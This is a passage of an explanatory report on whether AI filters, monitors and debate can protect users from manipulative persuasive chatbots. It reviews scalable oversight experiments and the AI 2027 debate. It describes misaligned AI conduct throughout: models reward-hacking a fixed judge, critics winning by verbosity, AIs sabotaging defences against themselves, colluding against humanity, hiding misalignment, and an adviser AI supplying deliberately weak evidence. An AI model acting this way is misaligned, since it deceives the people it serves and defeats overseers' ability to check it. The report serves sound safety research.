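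The trust-transfer reply also applies to assistants that notice manipulation for the user. A monitor can influence its user by flagging honest messages or by staying silent about dishonest ones. Even an innocent mistake can mislead, as Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) found in *Feeling the Facts* with a simulated fact-checking watch. The AI Watchdog researchers describe a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. Their result makes this worrying, because their watchdog changed people's decisions without making them report more manipulation. A company could use the same method to steer customers away from a competitor.

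The researchers therefore want independent auditors to check monitors as well as chatbots. They also want monitors to run on the user's own device, since a company that could read everyone's conversations could work out who is easiest to manipulate. Their prototype did not yet do this, and sent conversations to a classifier they hosted.

An honest and accurate monitor could still do harm by making a manipulative chatbot feel safe to use. Users might see the warnings, feel protected and keep talking when they would do better to leave, which the DISARM researchers call a "protective honeypot". If the remaining 3.3-point shift were real and added up across conversations, five conversations with DISARM would move someone slightly further than one conversation without it.

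Their experiment could not show whether people would leave, because everyone had to send at least seven messages. They suggest that monitors should respond in proportion to the danger, first helping people question the chatbot and later advising them to start a new conversation, switch to another assistant or ask a person.

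## Debates judged by a weaker party and the reliability of a weaker filter

A cheap filter on a voter's phone could improve every year and still be less capable than the campaign chatbot whose arguments it has to judge. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model that knows more than its supervisors, and their experiments with debate are useful evidence of what a weaker judge can do.

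### Two AIs argue and a weaker judge decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable AIs argue over a question while a less capable human judges. Each AI gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move in the board game Go is good, but if two champions play on to the end, the beginner can count the score. Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by treating the judge as a procedure H that can do only quick checks:

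- H(q): the judge answers question q alone.
- There is an x such that H(q, x): an AI proposes x, and the judge checks it.
- There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y): a second AI can raise any objection y, and x has to survive all of them.

Each extra round lets the same judge settle harder questions. For example, the judge could never count the primes below a trillion. Alice states the total, along with the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

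This works only if both debaters play perfectly and the judge gets the small steps right. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for ordinary arguments. Applied to persuasion, it suggests that a filter can succeed without being able to determine whether rent control works, provided that an opponent can pick out the weakest step in the chatbot's case and the filter can check that step. Success doesn't require winning the argument, only that a misleading case leaves the voter as undecided as before.

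### One adviser or two

Early tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers, and two copies of an AI model each argued for a different one over three rounds. For comparison, other judges heard a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

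Two later experiments used the same formats with people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 whether specific claims about it were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five set-ups on little-known facts about technologies such as supersonic aircraft.

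| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without help → with a lone adviser | Accuracy without help → with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The debate group in the last row started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. Its final accuracy was only nine percentage points higher than that of the group with a lone adviser, a difference that could be due to chance with about a hundred people in each group.

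Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for instance by having a model draft up to 16 arguments and send the most convincing. In debates, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. With a lone adviser, extra skill made the judges less accurate. So the effect of better persuasion on a weak judge seems to depend on whether someone equally skilled is arguing the other side.

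In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges with an adviser that could choose which answer to argue for. The judges believed the adviser as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. They were much better at rejecting its wrong answers when it faced an opponent. These results suggest that a cheap filter reading a campaign chatbot's messages by itself would be unreliable, because it is in the same position as a judge with only one adviser.

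Kenton and colleagues compared the formats on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a lone adviser on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent. An opponent may therefore help mainly by supplying missing information, and less by improving the judge's reasoning. Voters often lack information about housing, but a filter that can search the web lacks less of it, so an opponent might add less.

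### When a critic helps an AI judge

A filter is an AI judge, and AI judges benefit from debate less reliably than people do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of simply accepting them. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairings are too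 few to establish a rule, but anyone choosing a filter could test for both conditions beforehand.

In one of the successful pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. The critic's objections still made the judge much better at recognising wrong solutions. This is good evidence that checking a solution can be easier than producing one, at least for puzzles with a definite answer. In all three pairings, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a filter might need only a short objection from a capable critic.

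Very weak judges may do better still if their advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debates, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A campaign has no reason to make its chatbot cooperate, though, so a filter would have to supply both advisers itself.

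### How large a gap a judge can handle

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to measure what happens as the gap in ability grows. A player rated D points below an opponent should win with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player who is 400 points behind should win about 9% of games. Engels and colleagues gave each AI model a rating for general ability. They also gave it separate ratings for overseeing and for resisting oversight in four games, including a debate about tricky factual questions.

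In the debates, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. Two equally matched debaters cancel out each other's gains in skill, but a campaign chatbot that talks to a voter alone has no opponent to offset its gains, so this result is weaker support for a filter than it seems.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debates and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games, even when intermediate models each oversee a slightly stronger one. The higher rate for debate doesn't show that it is much safer, because a judge who tosses a coin also gets 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. On these estimates, a judge can barely tell who is right when the gap is that large. The general ratings came from a website where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer, so they are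 a rough measure of ability.

### Judges with familiar weaknesses

A debate can also fail because the judge rewards the wrong things. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and plenty of evidence shows that expertise doesn't remove such biases. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges favoured evidence that fitted their existing view, let an arbitrary number influence their estimates, or decided differently when the same facts were worded another way.

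AI judges have biases of their own. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a strong AI judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers merely swapped places. Asking several copies of a judge and taking a vote barely helps, because the copies make the same mistakes. For one family of models, the correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that they always err together. By a standard formula, five such copies are worth:

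5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent opinions

Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent either. A filter that polls several AIs may therefore make its users more confident than they should be.

Some arguments may also be too long or technical for any weak judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step, but that step may still use concepts the judge doesn't know. An argument about rents is easier to follow, but a dispute over how a study adjusted for rising incomes could also be too technical for a voter, or a weaker filter, to judge.

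### Whether truth has an advantage

A filter's weakness would matter less if true claims were naturally more persuasive than false ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), using a ten-question quiz that paid people for correct answers. On each question, a persuader argued in a live chat for either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful and were not allowed to search the web. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3.

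People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of truth, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, so there would have been a 40-point gap without any persuasion.

A fairer comparison takes account of how many answers each kind of persuasion could change. With truthful help from Claude, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 82.4%, and with deceptive advice it fell to 55.1%:

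- net share of errors corrected: (82.4 − 70.2) / (100 − 70.2) = 41%
- net share of right answers overturned: (70.2 − 55.1) / 70.2 = 22%

| Persuader | Errors corrected by arguing for the truth | Right answers overturned by arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% |

Truth did have an advantage of about 1.5 to 2.4 times. Rahman and colleagues' results with lone advisers also suggest an advantage for truth. Among people whose adviser disagreed with them, 75% of those who were initially wrong switched to the right answer, and 51% of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one.

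But the advantage may come from what people already knew. Someone who is guessing is easier to persuade than someone who knows the answer, and people who are right are less likely to be guessing. On an obscure subject where everybody is guessing, the advantage could disappear. The advantage was also too small to make a persuader of unknown honesty worth listening to. Averaging Claude's truthful and deceptive results gives an accuracy of 68.8%, slightly below what people achieved alone.

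As the quiz went on, people became less willing to follow Claude's false advice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its true advice did not detectably change. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers were less likely to follow its advice afterwards (61%, compared with 73% before). Even a filter that caught only some of a chatbot's falsehoods could strengthen this effect, because seeing them could make the user doubt the rest. But if an adviser told only one lie in a thousand statements, the filter and the user would both have few lies to catch.

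### What an imperfect filter lets through

Consider an invented case. A chatbot makes 37 claims in one conversation, as the AI debaters did on average, and a fifth of them are false. That is 7.4 false claims and 29.6 true ones. A filter catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly blocks 5% of the true ones:

- false claims that get through: 7.4 × 0.20 = 1.5
- true claims removed: 29.6 × 0.05 = 1.5

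Although the filter makes many mistakes, it cuts the share of false claims among those the voter reads from 20% to 5%. It would reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness much less. When researchers slowed the AI debaters, the debaters made about 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect, or about 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, removing about seven claims would reduce the chatbot's effect by 1.2 points out of about 13. This estimate is rough because slowing the AI also gave people more time to think.

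The calculation assumes that the chatbot ignores the filter. A campaign that noticed which claims got through could make more claims like them:

| What the chatbot does | False claims that reach the voter | True claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filter | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adapts until the filter catches only 40% of false claims | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Makes only true claims | 0 | 1.9 |

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this kind of adaptation. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The judge stayed the same throughout. Over time, the judge accepted more answers but fewer of them were correct, because the model was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems.

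The researchers then trained a critic alongside the model to argue against its answers. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. In early trials, critics that did not learn during training did not help.

A filter that nobody updates would probably deteriorate in the same way. A campaign would need many attempts to learn what the filter misses, but it would get them if the filter had millions of users. An opponent that keeps learning looks like a better defence, although it is also a skilled persuader and could have its own goals.

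### True facts, carefully chosen

When the chatbot makes only true claims, a fact-checking filter does no good and slight harm. Suppose 100 cities have tried rent control, and building slowed afterwards in 50 of them. A chatbot that describes 12 of those 50 makes 12 true claims but leaves the voter with a false impression. An opponent could correct it in one sentence by saying that building did not slow in the other 50. The opponent needs to know what the chatbot left out, but it doesn't have to present as many facts as the chatbot did.

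Irving and colleagues tested a miniature version of this problem. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing six pixels in total and could not lie about a pixel's value, so the dishonest player could mislead only through its choice of pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When the two players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

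The honest player did this well only when the liar had to name a digit at the start of the game and stick to it. If the liar could change its story, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. A filter might therefore do better if it first made the chatbot state exactly what it was trying to prove.

The players could also reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show that part of the image was blank. This is probably why most of the successful lies were claims that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Selective arguments about policy have the same weakness and need the same remedy, because the important fact is often that something did not happen.

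Even a good opponent would struggle to answer an argument made of many separate points. In the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater loses if a single statement is refuted, which keeps debates short. But a case against rent control that rests on 37 modest points still holds if one of them is refuted, and an opponent that answered all 37 would double what the voter has to read. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, but acknowledge that people often find arguments with many points hard to judge.

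### Filters that only delay or shorten

Some protections don't depend on understanding the message. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the story, which takes only a search for matching text. They also limited each debater to 150 words per turn, because AI judges tend to favour whoever writes more. Early versions of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments had no such limit, and the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not it was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

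A program that counts words can't be persuaded, however much more capable the persuader is. The trust-transfer reply is weak here, since anyone can check the program's count. The program also makes a persuader who uses only true claims less persuasive, as did the speed limit that eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters.

The price is that a simple limit removes good information along with bad. In the invented conversation, a limit that cut the chatbot from 37 claims to 12, without changing the share that are false, would compare with the fact-checking filter as follows:

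| Protection | False claims that reach the voter | True claims that reach the voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 29.6 |
| Fact-checking filter | 1.5 | 28.1 |
| Limit of 12 claims | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 9.1 |

The limit removes nearly as many falsehoods as the fact-checker, but it also removes two thirds of the truths. Someone using a chatbot to learn about housing would lose a lot of accurate information. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their own word limits kept critics from explaining subtle errors. A limit would be easier to justify for a campaign's chatbot than for a general assistant.

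A persuader could adapt to a limit by keeping its 12 best claims, which might be the most misleading ones. A limit also wouldn't stop the trusted adviser's one-sentence lie about the politician's aide. To stop that lie, a filter would have to understand the sentence and have some independent information about the aide.

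## Buterin and Kokotajlo on whether a protective AI can be trusted

A filter that could spot the lie about the politician's aide would also have to report it. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed about whether anyone could build such a filter in time.

They were discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In its darker ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and builds AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenBrain and American leaders wrongly believe the systems are aligned. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

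### Buterin's case for a personal analyser

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cancer and ageing become curable by 2029. He argues that if technology advances that fast, people will also use it to protect themselves, for instance by detecting new viruses early and removing the bugs from critical software.

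An AI could prevent these defences from being built by convincing enough people that they were unnecessary and that anyone working on them was a criminal. Buterin thinks a more fragmented internet would help, because no single system could then shape what everybody reads. He thinks people would also need an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. This AI would not have to match the persuader, because each person would face the persuader together with a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf".

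Buterin's existing example is a modest one, a Taiwanese app called Message Checker that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use something much more powerful within a few years would be very difficult. But it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions, and many of them already consult several AIs.

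### Kokotajlo's reply

The next day, Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments. He agreed that slower progress would leave more room for defences, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. He parted company with Buterin over the analyser. Put together, his comments make this argument:

1. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.
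2. An analyser only slightly weaker than the persuader would have to come from a company close behind OpenBrain. DeepCent might be close enough, but it has raced just as hard and its systems are misaligned too. American leaders would not trust its analyser, and they would be right.
3. Academics or a small company might work out in 2028 how to align an AI of roughly human ability. That would be too late, and OpenBrain's systems could obstruct them with regulation and distractions.
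4. Even a trustworthy rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. Several American companies within three months of the leader would be more reassuring, but making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than that.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. Tom Davidson, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, points out that an AI takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. This is a good argument about robot armies but a weaker one about persuasion, because a persuader needs no factories and can reach millions of people as soon as a company updates its chatbot. But a persuader that relies on trust, like the politician's AI adviser, needs time to earn it.

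The two men disagree less about filters than about which future to expect. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and *AI 2027* describes such a world. Kokotajlo challenged him to write an alternative scenario and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the analysers and when. The challenge is fair, but it is not an argument against filters in a world where several developers stay close in capability.

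Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people tend not to build defences early, even when they could. This problem doesn't depend on superintelligence. He asked where people can find the AI that talks someone out of a psychosis another AI induced, and why nobody built it beforehand. Some of the ability may already exist, since AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

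### Whether people would notice sabotage

In *AI 2027*, AI systems do nearly all the research, so they would also build the defences against themselves. Abram Demski argues in another comment that they could fail to produce any defence that would stop them, or produce a poor one.

Davidson suggests that the company test its AI for sabotage by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage, and the company can train the AI not to do it again.

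Kokotajlo doubts that such a gap would convince anyone. He argues that outside experts could already list the best ways to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and that OpenAI might not be doing any of the top ten, but that most people would not conclude the company was evil. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's staff would have far more power over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrust their AI, but he had imagined leaders who trust it. Davidson's test therefore works best when people are already suspicious, and a skilled persuader would try to prevent that suspicion.

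Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks whether people can learn to evaluate an AI's alignment matters more than whether they can build an aligned AI. A misaligned AI would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, perhaps for a long time, which could be hard if it were only somewhat more capable than they are. With such a test, people could choose a trustworthy filter without following its reasoning, which would answer much of the trust-transfer reply.

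The commenters also disagreed about whether misaligned AIs would collude. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against humanity and split the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of three such AIs might prefer to betray the others if people offered it 80% of all future resources, rather than the third it would get by colluding. Davidson added that people can back their promises with legal institutions, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe one another. But Thane Ruthenis argued that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tool it gave them for checking the deal.

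These arguments concern systems that don't exist, and none is conclusive, but they give reasons to doubt that AIs would always protect one another. A voter would still be unwise to rely on a filter that is honest only as long as honesty benefits it more than collusion.

### How much a doubtful filter helps

A filter can reduce the risk even if its alignment is as uncertain as the persuader's. Suppose, for example, that each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is 1% if their failures are independent, and 8% if a shared cause makes the filter misaligned in 80% of the cases where the persuader is.

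| | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both misaligned | 1% | 8% |
| Only the persuader misaligned | 9% | 2% |
| Only the filter misaligned | 9% | 2% |
| Neither misaligned | 81% | 88% |

Without a filter, a misaligned persuader reaches the user in 10% of cases. If an honest filter always stops it, adding a filter lowers that to 1% when failures are independent, but only to 8% when they are correlated. People are equally unsure whether the filter is honest in both cases.

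However, a misaligned filter can also do harm when the persuader is honest, for example by hiding good advice. Let h be the harm it does then, as a share of the harm that an unopposed misaligned persuader does. The total risk, in percentage points, is:

- independent failures: 1 + 9h
- correlated failures: 8 + 2h

If h is 1, both totals are 10, the same as with no filter, so the trust-transfer reply is exactly right and independence doesn't help. If h is 0.2, the totals are 2.8 and 8.4. A useful filter therefore has to fail for different reasons from the persuader and have less power to do harm.

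The example overstates the value of filters by assuming that an honest one catches everything, when a weaker filter often won't. It also assumes that two misaligned systems do no more harm than one, but a filter could make the persuader's lies more believable by vouching for them.

The 10% figure for misalignment suits a general assistant that people have reason to trust, but a campaign's chatbot is one-sided by design. If the chatbot misleads voters every time, a filter with a 10% chance of being misaligned reduces their exposure from all cases to 10% of them. The trust-transfer reply is therefore weaker when the persuader is openly partisan or a scam than when it is an assistant as reputable as the filter.

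### Evidence that models fail together

Making the same mistakes is not the same as sharing a hidden goal, but the correlation of about 0.95 between the errors of an AI judge's copies, from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gives a sense of scale. In the second column of the invented example, the correlation is:

(0.08 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.78

If misalignment were as strongly correlated as those copies' errors, the persuader and the filter would both be misaligned in about 9.6% of cases, and using a second copy of a chatbot to check the first would be almost useless.

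Demski gives a reason to expect models from different companies to share failures. Even hundreds of AI developers would use similar methods and data, and a model trained on text written by another AI can come to behave like it. This mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't measure its effect. *AI Watchdog* cites a benchmark, DarkBench, that found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Patterns this common suggest a shared cause, but we can't tell from the average whether two models would fail in the same conversation.

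How widely AI systems share a misalignment probably depends on its cause. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* mentions that a foreign government might tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty. A filter from an unconnected company would probably not have the same loyalty. But if the misalignment results from the standard way of training chatbots, the models of every company that trains them that way could have it, and buying the filter from another company would help much less.

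### Local, older, multiple and narrow filters

A filter that runs on the user's own device is harder for a company, or an AI acting through one, to change secretly from a distance. It also protects privacy. *AI Watchdog* cites a survey in which 82% of users rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Buterin asks for an AI that is both local and loyal, but moving a model to someone's phone doesn't change the goals it acquired in training, so a local model isn't necessarily loyal.

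Local filters may also be too weak. The writer Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, estimates that models anyone can download have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best ones, and Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose with a six-month gap. Gwern adds that few people want to run their own servers, and that a relative or a thief could access a machine kept at home. He prefers tamper-proof cloud servers that users could check remotely and connect to over encrypted links. These servers would protect the filter from interference, but its training could still be flawed.

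Using an older model as the filter has a different advantage. A persuader can't have sabotaged a filter that developers finished and locked away before the persuader existed, and people have had more time to find the older model's faults. But the filter and the persuader may still be related. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagines OpenBrain's earlier models colluding with a later one to hide its misalignment. Persuaders could also adapt to a filter that never changes. Such a filter could still detect contradictions in an argument, but it would lack information about recent events.

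If a user has filters from several suppliers, one aligned filter might be enough to warn them. If every failure were independent, the persuader and three filters would all be misaligned in only 0.01% of cases, but if a single flaw caused all the failures, three filters would be no better than one. Adding filters also makes disagreement more likely, since there is a 27% chance that at least one of three independent filters is misaligned, and the user then has to decide which to trust.

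It is hard to predict how a politician would react if their AIs contradicted each other. The forum post suggests they might devise a procedure for resolving disputes, come to distrust all the AIs, rely on a favourite or dismiss the contradiction as a glitch. Distrust would put them at a disadvantage, because rivals who trusted their AIs would work faster. In the post's example, the politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the politician later asks the same AI for evidence that the aide is loyal, it supplies the weakest arguments it can find. A second supplier's AI would help here only if it could see the relevant records and had the job of checking them. The post therefore recommends setting up such checks in advance and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate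 across a government.

Narrow tasks limit the damage a bad filter can do. A tool like Message Checker that only looks up links and rumours has few opportunities to influence an election, and testers can compare its answers with known cases. Narrowing the task is one way to make h small in the invented example. But a narrow filter would miss the selective use of true facts, which the forum post predicts AI persuaders will rely on more than outright lies. A filter with broad enough judgment to detect it is harder to test and has more opportunities to mislead.

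### Gwern's guardian angels

Gwern proposes to make a filter trustworthy by training it to emulate its user. This "guardian angel" would learn from one person's emails, chat logs and other writing to predict what that person would say and want. Whenever it was unsure, it would ask the person, then train on the answer so it wouldn't have to ask again. It would also screen incoming messages. Gwern thought about the problem after finding that a great-aunt no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams and had her daughter screen all her calls. He doubts he will be able to handle every scam himself a few years from now.

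The proposal addresses a real conflict of interest, since companies profit from chatbots by selling advertising and subscriptions. It might also make some attacks harder. An ordinary chatbot will work for anyone, so it may follow instructions hidden in an email. People have no reason to send their own passwords to a stranger, so a model trained to act as one particular person probably wouldn't send that person's.

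Gwern says guardian angels are one layer of defence and can't solve the wider alignment problem. The aim is only to keep a model close to one person's values for one lifetime, with the model frequently asking that person questions. He planned to test a simple prototype on his own writing in summer 2026. He argues that a finished system should cost more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, so the first users would be people like chief executives and researchers rather than elderly relatives.

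Commenters in a forum discussion of *Guardian Angels* doubted that a copy of someone would be an ally. One said that if a person wants to be famous, the copy might want fame for itself. Gwern says that the model should produce what its user would produce "but with higher quality". The same commenter objected that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem, because nobody knows how to make an emulated person more intelligent without distorting their values. Another expected new kinds of attack, such as messages that pose as information about the user's personality. A third, who had tried training models to match their own behaviour, reported that the results were always extremely biased and that the models flattered them.

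The problem of "higher quality" is especially awkward when an AI is meant to protect a voter from persuasion. An AI that faithfully copied the voter's judgment would probably find the same arguments convincing. It would still be useful, because it could look up all 37 claims in a conversation. But to catch an argument that would fool the voter even if they had unlimited time, it would need better judgment than the voter has. The voter could not then check its verdict by asking whether they would have reached the same one.

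Learning continuously from the user creates another weakness. If a persuader won the user over first, the guardian angel would learn the user's new opinions and might stop objecting to the persuader. Asking the user what they really want would not help by then. Gwern's prototype would also start from an existing general-purpose model. If many guardian angels started from the same model, a flaw in it could affect all of them, along with any persuader built on it.

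### A fact-checking watch that was sometimes wrong

Gupta and colleagues tested a simulated fact-checking watch with 34 university staff and students. Participants watched two sets of eight short videos, each making a true or false claim on an everyday subject such as health or animals. During one set, they wore a smartwatch that buzzed at false claims and displayed a short explanation. The researchers controlled the watch and deliberately made it err, so it was right 87.5% of the time. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

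Participants rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). With the watch, their average belief in the false claims fell from 3.6 to 2.4. Without it, their belief ended at 3.9. The deliberate errors had these effects:

| Claim | What the watch did | Approximate change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| False | Buzzed correctly | −1.5 |
| False | Missed it | About 0 |
| True | Stayed silent correctly | +1.5 |
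| True | Buzzed wrongly | −1 |

A false alarm therefore lowered belief in a true claim by about 2.5 points compared with correct silence. Participants could pause the video and search the web, but some admitted that they had waited for the buzz before making up their minds. *AI Watchdog* cites this experiment as evidence that a mistaken monitor can turn people away from accurate content.

The results on missed alarms are more encouraging. People did not take the lack of a buzz as proof of a claim, and they believed true claims about as much with the watch as without it. One participant with a background in physics became suspicious when the watch failed to buzz at a man who said he had built a car powered by radio waves. If this holds more widely, a filter that fails to flag a persuader's lies leaves people about as well off as having no filter, and most of the new danger comes from its power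 to discredit true claims.

But there were only 14 missed alarms, and nobody wore the watch for more than a few minutes. After a year of accurate warnings, people might well start to treat its silence as approval. Some participants already worried that they would accept misinformation by default if the watch missed it.

### When a filter only moves the risk

A filter is most likely to reduce the risk when its developer has no stake in the persuader, it uses a different underlying model, and it can warn people but not decide what they see. Such a filter is probably worth having against a campaign's chatbot or a scam, even if nobody can prove it is aligned. Its warnings should come with sources people can check, because the watch's false alarms were persuasive with only a line or two of explanation.

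A filter mostly moves the risk from the persuader to itself when the two share a developer or underlying model, or when the filter has as much control over its user's beliefs as the persuader had. An assistant that reads all of someone's messages, summarises the news and recommends decisions could do as much damage as anything it blocks. Guardian angels that worked as Gwern hopes would come close to posing this risk, because their users would have the most reason to stop checking them.

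Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if one developer gets far ahead and its systems are misaligned. No independent filter of similar ability would then exist, and a filter from the leading developer could share the persuader's goals. The people best placed to prevent this are those who can keep several developers at similar levels of capability and fund alignment tests before anyone needs them. Buterin's analysers depend on that work, which voters can't do by choosing a better app.

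## Grok as a fact-checker and the power of whoever runs a filter

A filter with no hidden goals can still mislead people if the company that runs it tells it to. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how this can happen. Since March 2025, people on X, the social network that Musk also owns, have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in public. Several times in 2025, its answers on political subjects changed because someone at xAI had changed its instructions.

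### How people use it

"Is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on X, according to the news site Indicator. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a higher share, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages. It also found that the median reply got 44 views, so most answers probably reach few people besides the person who asked.

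People were still asking Grok to check facts in early 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a random tenth of the January and February requests that used one of four phrases, such as "is this correct". Their sample of 47,899 requests implies a total of about 480,000, or roughly 8,000 a day. Grok typically answered within a minute.

Grok rated posts "true" in 51.4% of its clear verdicts. If those verdicts are right, people who ask for a check are about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as a false one. A filter that only flags falsehoods would do little for people who doubt accurate posts.

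### Whether its verdicts are right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, the sample was 188 posts and the gap almost disappeared (57.9% against 59.3%).

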